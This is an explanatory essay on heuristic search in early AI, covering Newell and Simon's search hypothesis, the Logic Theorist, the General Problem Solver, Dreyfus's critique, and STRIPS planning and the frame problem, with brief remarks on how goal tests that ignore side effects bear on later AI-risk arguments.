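# Heuristic search in classical AI and its legacy in arguments about AI risk

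## What Newell and Simon claimed about search

Heuristic search is a way of solving problems in which a person or program generates candidate solutions, tests them against a goal, and uses rules of thumb to decide which to try first. The idea dominated the first decade of artificial intelligence research. Its best-known advocates were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University, who began writing problem-solving programs in the mid-1950s with Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation. In October 1975 Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, and used the award lecture to set out in general terms what they thought they had learned from their programs. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the text of that lecture, appeared in print in March 1976.

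Newell and Simon's claim about search supports the view that an intelligent system chooses an action by generating options and testing their results against a goal. Much early writing about the dangers of advanced AI relies on this view, or something close to it, without arguing for it. Newell and Simon's own version had conditions that later readers often forget.

### Problem spaces and why they explode

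Describing a search requires a problem space (many authors say "state space"), which is the set of situations a problem solver can represent, together with the moves that lead from one to another. Each move is called an operator. Anderson (1993) characterizes an operator by what must be true before it applies and by what it changes. One of his examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks of different sizes on three pegs. A player may move a disk only if it is on top of its peg and smaller than any disk on the destination peg, and the move changes the disk's location. Three disks allow 27 arrangements, so the whole problem space fits on a sheet of paper. The goal test decides whether a candidate counts as a solution. In this puzzle, it checks whether all three disks are on the target peg.

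Few problem spaces are small enough to write out on paper. The branching factor, the number of moves available at each step, determines how fast a search grows. With B moves at each of D steps, there are B to the power D paths, a number that quickly becomes unmanageable as D increases.

| Moves at each step | Paths after 2 steps | Paths after 4 steps | Paths after 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
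| 5 | 25 | 625 | 15,625 |
| 30 | 900 | 810,000 | 729,000,000 |

Chess sits in the bottom row. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the consequences before anyone had a chess program to run. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the typical number of legal moves at about 30, which makes roughly a thousand possibilities for one move by each side and about 10¹²⁰ lines of play for a game of forty moves. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would, he wrote, need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (He was being generous to the machine. The division gives about 10¹⁰⁶.)

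A heuristic is a rule or estimate for choosing which candidates to try first, and it is often but not always right. In chess, for example, a queen is conventionally worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. A program can add up these values and prefer positions in which it is ahead, which is usually sensible but can occasionally be disastrous. Shannon thought one could probably find a counterexample to any chess principle of this sort. Newell, Shaw and Simon used heuristics slightly differently in their 1958 chess program. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*, the program used rules of thumb from well-known chess strategy to reduce the number of moves it explored.

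### Two hypotheses and a definition

The lecture contains two hypotheses, and the hypothesis about search depends on the one about symbols. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds physical patterns (symbols), builds them into larger expressions, and has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, meaning the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. It can also stand for a process, which the system can then carry out. General-purpose computers fit this description closely, and Newell and Simon thought human beings fit it too.

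Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to become generally intelligent. Their standard for general intelligence is the scope of human action, which they describe as behavior that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

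The heuristic search hypothesis concerns how an intelligent system works. Solutions to problems take the form of symbol structures, and a symbol system solves problems "by generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure".

Newell and Simon offered both hypotheses as generalizations from experience and compared them to the germ theory of disease. Many diseases are not caused by germs, but the germ theory is still accepted because it helps doctors know what kind of cause to look for. By that standard, a few cases of intelligence without search would not refute the heuristic search hypothesis.

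The hypothesis rests on a definition of what it means to state and solve a problem. To state a problem is to supply a test for solutions and a generator that produces candidates. To solve it is to generate a candidate that passes the test. Newell and Simon present this as an answer to the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for what they do not know, and how they would recognize it if they found it. A person can have the test without having the solution, as a chess beginner can recognize checkmate long before being able to force it.

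Newell and Simon ask why a problem solver doesn't immediately generate a solution that passes the test. They reply that this is "what we do when we wish and dream". A chess player can dream of a strategy that defeats every possible reply, but in real chess, "Move generators there are; winning move generators there are not", whether the player is human or machine.

If a problem is defined as a test plus a generator, then solving problems is more or less search by definition, and it is hard to see what observation could count against the hypothesis. Newell and Simon come close to raising this difficulty themselves when they wonder whether the study of problem solving could have been anything other than the study of search. Most of the substance of their view is in what they say about how a generator comes to produce good candidates early.

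### An equation solved without branching

They begin with school algebra. The problem is to solve AX + B = CX + D, and the test accepts any expression X = E for which AE + B = CE + D. A crude generator could propose numbers one after another and substitute each into the equation. A better one compares the equation in front of it with the form a solution must have, and removes whatever does not belong:

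- AX + B = CX + D has an unwanted CX on the right. Subtract CX from both sides.
- (A − C)X + B = D has an unwanted B on the left. Subtract B from both sides.
- (A − C)X = D − B has an unwanted coefficient. Divide both sides by A − C, assuming it is not zero.
- X = (D − B)/(A − C) has the required form.

The equation 5X + 3 = 2X + 15 becomes 3X + 3 = 15, then 3X = 12, then X = 4. Substituting 4 for X makes both sides 23.

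Two kinds of information keep this search small. The first is that every permitted change to the equation leaves the solution unchanged, which is true for all problems of this type. The second is the remaining differences between the current expression and the desired one, which change at each step. Choosing a move because it reduces such a difference is called means-ends analysis. It was the central technique of the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell, Shaw and Simon had running by about 1957.

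The branching factor is 1, and 1 to any power is 1. This is a property of the particular generator, not of algebra. The problem space is infinite, since a solver could add 7 to both sides, or multiply through by 12, and go on like that forever. But this generator has part of the test built into it and never produces an equation with a different solution. Newell and Simon admit that the example may look pathological, since it has a few trials in it and no errors. They still call it search, a word they use for everything from blind trial and error to a procedure that goes straight to the answer.

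### Scarce resources and the task of intelligence

Newell and Simon restrict their hypothesis to systems whose computing resources are scarce relative to the complexity of the situations they face. They could imagine a machine that explores an exponentially growing tree in parallel, taking no longer over each new level than over the last. They set it aside as irrelevant to real computers and people, though some later thought experiments about AI risk depend on such a machine. Heuristics are needed only because a system with limited resources cannot try everything. It has to keep deciding what to do next, and its intelligence consists in making those decisions well.

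It follows that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. According to the lecture, grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches before choosing a move, while some chess programs of the time explored a million or more and played like competent amateurs. A task is a problem because it would take a great deal of search without enough knowledge, whereas a solver that knows enough goes directly to the goal. The task of intelligence is therefore "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search", which is nearly the reverse of the popular idea that a cleverer machine looks through more possibilities.

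A system cannot always avoid an exponential explosion of search. If solutions are scattered at random through the space of candidates, no system can do better than any other except by luck. Newell and Simon therefore give three conditions for intelligence to appear at all: the space must have some order or pattern, the pattern must be detectable, and the generator of candidates must be able to behave differently depending on the pattern it detects.

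For example, a lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 possible combinations. If the lock gives no clue to the right one, a clever burglar has no advantage over a dull one. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the space of combinations has a pattern, and a burglar who can hear the clicks and uses them to set one dial at a time needs to try at most 40 settings.

In most domains, a program has only weak information about which steps lead to the goal. A selective generator usually lowers the branching factor without bringing it down to 1, so the number of paths still grows exponentially. A chess program that considers 5 moves instead of 30 faces 15,625 paths after six steps rather than 729 million, but after thirteen steps it faces more than a billion. AI researchers therefore developed a few general techniques for guiding a search that branches. Best-first search continues from whichever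 situation looks closest to the goal, and means-ends analysis helps choose the next step from there. In games, alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

Newell and Simon call these weak methods because they control the explosion without preventing it. A problem solver resorts to them when neither its knowledge nor the structure of the problem is enough to lead it directly to a solution. Linear programming, by contrast, finds the best value of a quantity under linear constraints by a computation that may be long but never branches, and every step leads toward a solution. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities has no such direct procedure.

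Newell and Simon made only modest claims about how well search had worked by 1975. Few programs solved problems at a professional level. The best-known exceptions were Arthur Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds. They also doubted that brute-force search would ever produce good chess. It was possible in theory, but two decades of modest results had made it seem much less likely.

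In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a machine that examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½, and after that nobody could maintain the doubt in its original form. IBM's own account, *Deep Blue*, credits brute-force computing power, but Simon disagreed. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan attributed the result to calculation, while Simon and Toshinori Munakata attributed most of the machine's recent improvement to chess knowledge. They estimated that pruning had already reduced Deep Blue's branching factor to four or five. At that rate, doubling the machine's speed since the 1996 match added less than one move of depth, yet grandmasters saw a change in the quality of its play. This is a good argument about the improvement between the two matches, but a much weaker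 one about the level Deep Blue had already reached by searching on a scale that no grandmaster approaches.

### Intelligence without much search

A late section of the lecture, "Intelligence Without Much Search", discusses how a system might extract more information from a problem and so search less. This fits poorly with the idea that Newell and Simon simply equated intelligence with search.

One proposal was to reuse information found during a search. Chess programs rediscovered the same weakness in many positions because they used each finding only at the point in the tree where they had made it. Hans Berliner was trying to trace a weakness back to the move that caused it, so that a program could take the weakness into account in every position descending from that move.

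A bolder proposal was to replace search with recognition. Research on chess masters suggested that much of their skill lies in stored patterns of pieces, each linked to suitable actions. Newell and Simon estimated that master-level play requires about 50,000 patterns. Gobet explains in *Chunks* that this order-of-magnitude estimate comes from computer simulations and mathematical extrapolations by Simon and Kevin Gilmartin, who gave a range of 10,000 to 100,000. The reasoning behind the proposal does not depend on the exact number. A rare pattern can carry a great deal of information if it is closely tied to the structure of the problem, and this matters most in irregular domains that no simple formula describes.

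Recognition is hard to reconcile with the heuristic search hypothesis. A chess master may see a familiar pattern, think of one move and play it without checking. A generator produced one candidate, but it is hard to find the test. This could be described as search with a branching factor of 1, as in the algebra example, but Newell and Simon write of "substituting recognition for search", which suggests that they saw recognition as something different. If so, a system with good enough recognition would hardly search at all, and by the standards of their lecture it would be no less intelligent.

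Their last proposal was to change the problem space itself. In their example, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard of 64 squares, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 that remain. One could try every arrangement, given what they call "heavenly patience", but including color in the description makes the search unnecessary. The missing corners have the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each color, so no covering exists.

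McCarthy (1964) had already conjectured in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* that programs would find this problem very difficult, and general-purpose solvers still do. Heule, Kiesl and Biere explain why in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*. The usual encoding has a variable for each place a domino could go and a rule that exactly one domino covers each square. The encoding doesn't include color, so a program would have to invent the idea. In a 2018 competition for solvers of logical formulas, no entrant solved the two largest boards, 19 and 20 squares on a side, within 5,000 seconds.

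Heule and his co-authors then found a different short argument. Two horizontal dominoes, stacked one directly above the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. Any covering that contains the horizontal pair can therefore be swapped for one that does not, so a solver can ignore that pair everywhere. Ruling out this pattern and one other made 50-by-50 boards easy. The researchers noticed the trick while reading proofs that one of their own programs had generated, so the idea came partly from a machine, although people had to recognize that it was useful.

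The gap between representations has since widened. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) report in *Apply All, Prove Once* that a leading solver using the standard encoding produces a proof of more than 65 million clauses for a 20-by-20 board. They could generate proofs for boards more than 1,000 squares on a side when they instead built the proof around counters that track the mismatch between the two colors.

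Newell and Simon were not sure that changing a problem's representation avoids search. They wrote that it may only move the search from a space of solutions to a space of possible representations, and they left open how a system might conduct that search.

### Four questions to put to a search

For any system that might be searching, it helps to ask what generates the candidates, what tests them, what limits the search, and what happens to things the test does not cover.

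The lecture discusses generators, tests and limits, but not the things a test leaves out. These omissions matter little in algebra, where anyone who wants the value of X wants nothing else from the procedure. They already matter in chess, and writers on AI risk later made them a central concern. In the design that Shannon sketched, the rules of the game generate the moves, a formula tests the resulting positions by scoring them, and the machine's speed limits how far ahead it can look. The terms he wrote out cover the pieces, certain pawn weaknesses, and mobility, with each extra legal move worth a tenth of a pawn. He listed an exposed king as a weakness elsewhere in the paper and warned that the formula needed many more terms, but none of those he wrote out measures the king's safety. A machine that used only those terms would give that safety no weight, so it would sacrifice it for anything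 that raised the score. It would strip the cover from its own king to gain a single extra legal move, unless the attack that followed came soon enough for it to see.

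## The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon's 1976 hypotheses drew heavily on two programs they had written with Shaw two decades earlier. The Logic Theorist, designed in 1955 and 1956, proved theorems in elementary logic, and some historians call it the first AI program. The General Problem Solver (GPS) followed in 1957. Its designers meant it to work on any problem stated in the right form.

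Before the Logic Theorist had a computer to run on, Simon tested it with people. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) describes how his wife, his children and some graduate students served as "human components", carrying out the program's instructions by hand. RAND's JOHNNIAC computer produced the first machine proof in August 1956.

### Working backwards from the theorem

The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Its notation uses ⊃ for "implies", ∨ for "or" and ~ for "not". The part used for the Logic Theorist starts from five axioms and defines p ⊃ q as ~p ∨ q.

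A program can prove a theorem by enumerating proofs. It writes down the axioms, then everything that follows from them in one step, then in two, and stops when it reaches the theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys at typewriters who would eventually produce every book in the museum. The algorithm would find a proof in the end, but the rules let a program replace a variable with any expression, so the number of possible steps is unlimited, and the algorithm doesn't use the target theorem to choose among them.

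The Logic Theorist started from the theorem and looked for something that would yield it. It had three methods:

- Substitution looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the target when other expressions replace its variables. To prove (p ⊃ ~p) ⊃ ~p, take the axiom (p ∨ p) ⊃ p and put ~p in place of p. The result is (~p ∨ ~p) ⊃ ~p, which is the target by the definition of ⊃.
- Detachment applies when the target is B and the program knows some theorem of the form A ⊃ B. It then tries to prove A.
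- Chaining applies when the target is A ⊃ C. If the program knows A ⊃ B, it tries to prove B ⊃ C, and if it knows B ⊃ C, it tries to prove A ⊃ B. For example, p ⊃ (p ∨ p) and (p ∨ p) ⊃ p together give p ⊃ p.

Detachment and chaining replace a problem with a subproblem, which the program tests by substitution. If the test fails, the subproblem becomes a new target.

Moews and Shrager ran a 1963 teaching version of the program and printed its proof of theorem 2.55, ~p ⊃ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ q). The program first tried substitution on the theorem and on two rewritten forms of it, but failed. It found that the right-hand side of an earlier theorem, (p ∨ q) ⊃ (~p ⊃ q), would match the target if (p ∨ q) ⊃ q replaced q. By detachment, it had to prove only the left-hand side, which had become p ∨ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ q). That is theorem 2.25, so the proof was complete after four attempts at substitution.

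In this example, the Logic Theorist reduced its search by comparing two expressions to determine that q should be replaced by (p ∨ q) ⊃ q. A program that enumerated proofs would have to find that replacement among endlessly many others. As in the algebra example, part of the test was built into the generator.

It gained this speed by sacrificing completeness. Enumeration eventually finds a proof of every theorem, but Newell, Shaw and Simon explained that their program could never prove theorem 2.13, p ∨ ~~~p. The 1956 version also stopped creating subproblems after 50 substitution attempts, so it could give up on a theorem that its methods were able to prove.

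### What the Logic Theorist proved

The Logic Theorist, running on the JOHNNIAC, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia*. Being able to use every earlier theorem in the book, including those it had failed to prove, helped it considerably. The short proof of theorem 2.55 depends on two earlier theorems that the 1963 version had failed to prove.

Only people had executed the 1956 version of the Logic Theorist until it was run on a computer seventy years later. Moews first had to repair a routine that could go on substituting an expression into itself forever. The repaired program proved 40 of the chapter's 52 theorems. In May 1956 Newell and Simon had said, based on their hand simulations, that it would prove the theorems of the chapter, which was somewhat too optimistic. Moews and Shrager also found that this version could report that a proof existed but could not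 print it.

The program's best-known result is its proof of theorem 2.85, which falls outside the 52 theorems because they end at 2.64. The proof was shorter and more direct than Whitehead and Russell's. Simon showed it to Russell, who was delighted. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper on the proof that listed the program as a co-author, because it considered a new proof of an elementary theorem not worth publishing. Nobody had programmed it to look for elegant proofs. Its test accepted any valid proof, regardless of length, which does no harm in logic.

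The Logic Theorist's achievement soon looked less impressive. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) thought it significant that a program by the logician Hao Wang had proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. Wang used a different system of rules, in which each step backwards removes a logical symbol, so every formula soon breaks down into pieces that are simple to check. This is the same kind of improvement as coloring the checkerboard in the domino problem. It shows that much of the difficulty the Logic Theorist overcame came from the way *Principia* sets out its proofs. It doesn't show that heuristics are useless, since most problems have no procedure like Wang's.

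### Differences, operators and subgoals

The Logic Theorist worked only on problems in logic. The General Problem Solver (GPS) separated its problem-solving method, means-ends analysis, from the facts about a particular problem, which a person supplied as data.

Newell and Simon illustrated means-ends analysis with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, so the parent has to contact one, and so on.

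GPS used a table that linked each kind of difference between the present situation and the goal to the operators that might reduce it. The program compared the situation with the goal, picked the most important difference and looked up an operator. If the operator applied, GPS used it and compared again. If not, GPS set up a subgoal to remove the obstacle and worked on it in the same way.

GPS searched depth-first, working on the newest subgoal until it succeeded or failed and only then returning to the previous one. To keep the chain of subgoals from growing without end, GPS could drop a subgoal that looked harder than the goal it served.

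The Tower of Hanoi shows the method at its best. All three disks start on the left peg and must end on the right one. Each disk on the wrong peg is a difference, and the largest such disk is the most important difference. The only operator moves a disk. Each row below is one step of the method.

| Current goal | Obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large disk to right peg | Medium and small disks on top of it | Subgoal: medium disk to middle peg |
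| Medium disk to middle peg | Small disk on top of it | Subgoal: small disk to right peg |
| Small disk to right peg | None | Move 1 |
| Medium disk to middle peg | None | Move 2 |
| Large disk to right peg | Small disk on the right peg | Subgoal: small disk to middle peg |
| Small disk to middle peg | None | Move 3 |
| Large disk to right peg | None | Move 4 |
| Medium disk to right peg | Small disk on top of it | Subgoal: small disk to left peg |
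| Small disk to left peg | None | Move 5 |
| Medium disk to right peg | None | Move 6 |
| Small disk to right peg | None | Move 7 |

The method solved the puzzle in seven moves, the minimum, and made no wrong moves. It used each obstacle to determine what to do next, without listing the 27 arrangements or comparing routes through them.

Means-ends analysis can also mislead. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. Partway through, one missionary and one cannibal have to row back together. This takes the party further from its goal, so a solver that could only make moves that reduced the difference would get stuck there.

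### Where the method came from

Newell, Shaw and Simon took means-ends analysis from watching people solve logic problems. They gave college students who had never studied logic a list of twelve rules for changing one expression into another, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. To the students, the expressions were meaningless strings of symbols. One student said he was looking for a way to get rid of a ⊃. This was an example of means-ends analysis, because he had noticed a difference and wanted an operator that would remove it.

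Newell and Simon then compared such transcripts with the steps GPS took on the same kind of problem. Dreyfus quotes their 1961 conclusion that the "fragmentary evidence" made GPS "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. Their caution was warranted, because they had put means-ends analysis into the program after hearing people use it on these problems, so some agreement with the transcripts was to be expected. The students were also novices working with symbols that meant nothing to them, and people in that position have little to guide them except visible differences.

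### What the encoder had already done

George Ernst wrote his dissertation at the Carnegie Institute of Technology on the generality of the General Problem Solver (GPS). In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) treated generality as largely a matter of how a program represents its problems. Their 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, describes a version of the program applied to eleven kinds of task. It solved missionaries and cannibals, the Tower of Hanoi, some symbolic integrals, a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, and a problem in which a monkey must move a box to reach some bananas. It also parsed sentences and continued series of letters. It failed to cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, and could not discover that the task was impossible.

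This was a wide range for a program of the 1960s, but the problems were small, and Ernst and Newell were studying how many kinds of problem GPS could handle, not how hard a problem it could solve. Each task also required a good deal of preparation by a person, who had to decide how to represent the situations, write the operators with their conditions, choose which differences GPS would check for, rank them by importance, and specify which operators were relevant to which differences.

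The ranking alone could make a problem easy or hard. In the Tower of Hanoi, the large disk should rank first. If the encoder had ranked the small disk first, GPS would have put the small and medium disks on the target peg, then had to remove both to let the large one through. An encoder who knows to rank the large disk first already knows most of the solution.

The encoder also decided what could go wrong. In missionaries and cannibals, the goal is to get all six people to the far bank, and only a rule forbidding certain crossings represents the danger to the missionaries. Without that rule, GPS would take the party through positions where, in the story, the cannibals would eat the missionaries. It would still reach its goal, because nothing in its problem space represents eating anybody. None of GPS's tasks had side effects, because each problem contained only what the encoder had put in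 it.

In a December 1962 paper, Newell discussed problems in how GPS and its relatives were organized and admitted that most remained at least partly unsolved. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he devoted more and more of his later work to overcoming the inflexibility of these early models.

### Dreyfus's objection

Simon had been less guarded in public, predicting in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus pointed out that in October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's own chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. He saw the same pattern of early success, large promises and then unexpected difficulty across the field.

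Dreyfus's explanation was that people do not solve problems the way these programs did. He used the term "fringe consciousness" for our dim awareness of things we are not attending to, which can still draw us toward what matters. His main example was a chess player thinking aloud, from a transcript that Newell and Simon had published themselves. The player first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended and felt that there must be some way to exploit it. He then began to work through moves and replies, which Dreyfus called "counting out". A search program can imitate the counting out, but Dreyfus argued that it leaves out the earlier step, in which the player grasped where to look without going through the options.

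Dreyfus thought people could also tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and could cope with ambiguity without first making everything precise. These abilities gave him a reason to distrust success on small problems. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books explained that researchers assumed going from simple to complex was "just moving from less to more", and that Dreyfus rejected this assumption. A method that works when someone has already picked out the relevant facts may be no help in picking them out.

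AI researchers were furious. Seymour Papert of MIT complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his inability to imagine how an algorithm might work as a reason to believe none could. This is a fair criticism of his claims about what computers could never do, but it has less force against his claim that existing programs left something out.

Newell and Simon had a better reply in their theory of recognition. A chess master can notice an undefended rook without counting out options, because a stored pattern brings the weakness to mind. Recognition then supplies a few promising moves, and search checks them. On this account, the player in the transcript was doing what a good generator should do, and a computer could carry out everything in the early step.

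That is a good answer about chess, but anyone who gives it concedes much of Dreyfus's argument, because recognition now does most of what he said search could not do. There was little recognition in the Logic Theorist, which compared the shapes of expressions, or in GPS, which looked up differences in a table that a person had written.

The reply is much weaker as an explanation of how people tell what is essential. A stored chess pattern consists of pieces on squares, so someone has already decided that the pieces and squares matter and the color of the table does not. Whoever encoded a problem for GPS made the same kind of decision. Outside games and puzzles, people are not given such a description, and finding one can be the hardest part of the problem. In 1976 Newell and Simon still had no account of how a system would find one.

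Dreyfus went further and wrongly concluded that major progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would need "computers of an entirely different sort" from digital ones. Digital computers now translate well and recognize what is in a photograph, two tasks on which he had found the field stagnating. They use neural networks that learn from examples which features matter, so nobody has to specify those features in advance as the encoders of GPS did.

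## STRIPS and planning as search

The puzzles that GPS solved involved only a few facts, but a robot in a building has to keep track of rooms, doors, walls and objects, most of which have nothing to do with its current task. In the late 1960s, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California were building such a robot, a cart about the size of a small refrigerator with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. They called the robot Shakey because its camera shook so much when the cart moved. It could recognize large boxes and push them from place to place.

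Shakey's planning program was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described the program as searching through models of the world for one in which the goal is true. Richard Fikes had come to SRI from Carnegie Mellon, where he had learned the methods of GPS, while Nils Nilsson's group worked on logic and automatic theorem proving. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall that the program combined the two approaches.

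### A box, a door and an unfinished proof

STRIPS represents a situation as a set of facts in formal logic. Each operator has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can use it. It also has a delete list of facts that stop being true and an add list of facts that become true. To predict the result of an action, the program removes the facts on the delete list from the set and adds those on the add list.

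Suppose a robot must push a box into the next room. The robot starts at the window, the box is in the corner, and the door is shut. The operators below are simplified and follow Fikes and Nilsson's style. In them, x and y can be any two of three places in the first room: the window, the corner and the doorway.

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from x to y | Robot at x | Robot at x | Robot at y |
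| Push box from x to y | Robot at x, box at x | Robot at x, box at x | Robot at y, box at y |
| Open door | Robot at doorway, door shut | Door shut | Door open |
| Push box through door | Robot at doorway, box at doorway, door open | Robot at doorway, box at doorway | Robot in room 2, box in room 2 |

The goal is a single fact, "box in room 2". STRIPS first uses its theorem prover to try to derive this from the current facts. This fails, so STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as the difference between the situation and the goal. It then looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue. The add lists replace the table of differences that a person had to write for GPS.

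Only "push box through door" adds the needed fact, so its preconditions become a subgoal. The prover cannot derive that the box is at the doorway, but pushing it there from the corner would make this true. The robot must be in the corner to do that, and it can go there from its current position at the window. STRIPS applies these two operators and returns to the preconditions it had postponed, of which only the open door is still unmet.

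| Action | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Start) | Robot at window, box at corner, door shut |
| Go from window to corner | Robot at corner, box at corner, door shut |
| Push box from corner to doorway | Robot at doorway, box at doorway, door shut |
| Open door | Robot at doorway, box at doorway, door open |
| Push box through door | Robot in room 2, box in room 2, door open |

The proof now succeeds and STRIPS stops. If it had dealt with the shut door first, it would have sent the robot to the doorway, then to the corner, then back to the doorway with the box. That plan has five actions instead of four, and it passes the same test. STRIPS didn't guarantee the shortest plan. In one of Fikes and Nilsson's tasks the robot had to turn on a light switch that was too high to reach, and the plan had it climb onto a box, climb off again, push the box to the switch and climb back on. (The real Shakey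 could neither climb boxes nor work switches.)

The searches were small. STRIPS generated 21 nodes, or subproblems, for the light switch task, and 13 of them were on the path to the solution. It generated 12 for a trip to another room, and 11 were on the path. STRIPS still spent 123 seconds planning the trip, 105 of them on theorem proving.

### What an action leaves alone

When the robot in the example opens the door, the box stays at the doorway, although no operator specifies this. STRIPS assumes that an action changes only the facts its operator lists as changed. Fikes and Nilsson later thought that this convention was arguably their main technical contribution.

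Logic alone does not let a planner conclude that an action leaves everything else unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) raised this difficulty, which AI researchers call the frame problem, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new color, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. It should now be a blue object in the garden, but the rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they allow for the possibility that moving it changed its color. The obvious remedy is to add a rule that moving leaves color alone, another that painting leaves position alone, and so on. With M actions and N properties, this takes nearly M × N extra rules,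 so a modest robot with 50 actions and 200 properties to track would need almost 10,000.

Cordell Green's earlier planner at SRI relied entirely on theorem proving and needed rules of this kind. In *STRIPS*, a technical note written before the program was finished, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) pointed out that such a planner might have to prove after every step that a box was still where it had been. Green's planner also mixed a search through situations with a search through proofs. STRIPS separated the two searches and used the theorem prover only to answer questions about one situation at a time. It easily solved a three-box problem that Green's planner had failed to solve.

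The STRIPS assumption is that an operator changes only the facts on its two lists, and all other facts carry over without any rule or proof. This sidesteps the frame problem, since the program computes each new situation outside logic, but it also means that whoever writes an operator has to foresee all its effects. Suppose a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard. If the operator lists only the cup's change of location, the program will still record the spoon as being in the cupboard.

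Fikes and Nilsson dealt with part of this by linking facts to the facts they depend on, so that "box 1 is next to box 2" disappears when either box moves. In their retrospective they still called their solution "vague and flawed". Logicians have since found workable ways to state what actions leave unchanged. Philosophers still argue over the broader question of how a system could tell what is relevant. Dreyfus thought this led to a regress, because picking out the relevant features requires recognizing the context, which itself requires picking out relevant features.

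### When one goal undoes another

STRIPS and other planners of the early 1970s tended to work on one goal at a time, an approach that can fail even with three blocks on a table. Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is beside them. The robot can move one block at a time, and only if that block has nothing on it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A planner that starts with "A on B" moves C to the table and puts A on B. To get B onto C, it then has to take A off again, which undoes the first goal. If it then restores that goal, it uses five moves in total. Starting with "B on C" takes seven moves, because the planner puts B on C while C is still on top of A. The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first and last moves serve one goal and the middle move serves the other, so a planner that finishes one goal before starting the next can't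 find this plan.

This puzzle is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman of MIT, whose thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, described a program that kept a library of procedures and wrote a new one when none of them applied. Other researchers changed how planners build plans. In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, Sacerdoti (1975) represented a plan as a set of actions whose order is only partly fixed, so a planner can insert a step for one goal between two steps for another. In *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously*, Waldinger (1981) proposed making a plan for one goal and then modifying it to achieve the second. Stacking blocks became a standard exercise for planners and, much later, for language models.

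### How hard planning can get

Better planners could not remove all the difficulty. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and at least as hard as any other problem in it. Computer scientists usually assume that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as deciding whether a round trip through a list of cities can be kept under a given length.

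Time is the obstacle because plans can be extremely long. With n facts, each true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. For example, 40 facts can represent the digits of a binary counter, with one operator for each kind of carry. Counting from all zeros to all ones then takes about 1.1 trillion actions, and no shorter plan exists.

Memory is less of an obstacle, because a program can establish that a plan exists without storing it. The program picks a possible halfway situation and checks whether half the steps can lead there from the start, then whether the other half can lead from there to the goal. It does each check in the same way, reusing the memory from the first for the second, and tries every halfway situation if necessary. For 40 facts, about 40 halvings reduce the problem to single actions, so the program needs to hold only a few dozen situations at once, though it could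 take impractically long to run.

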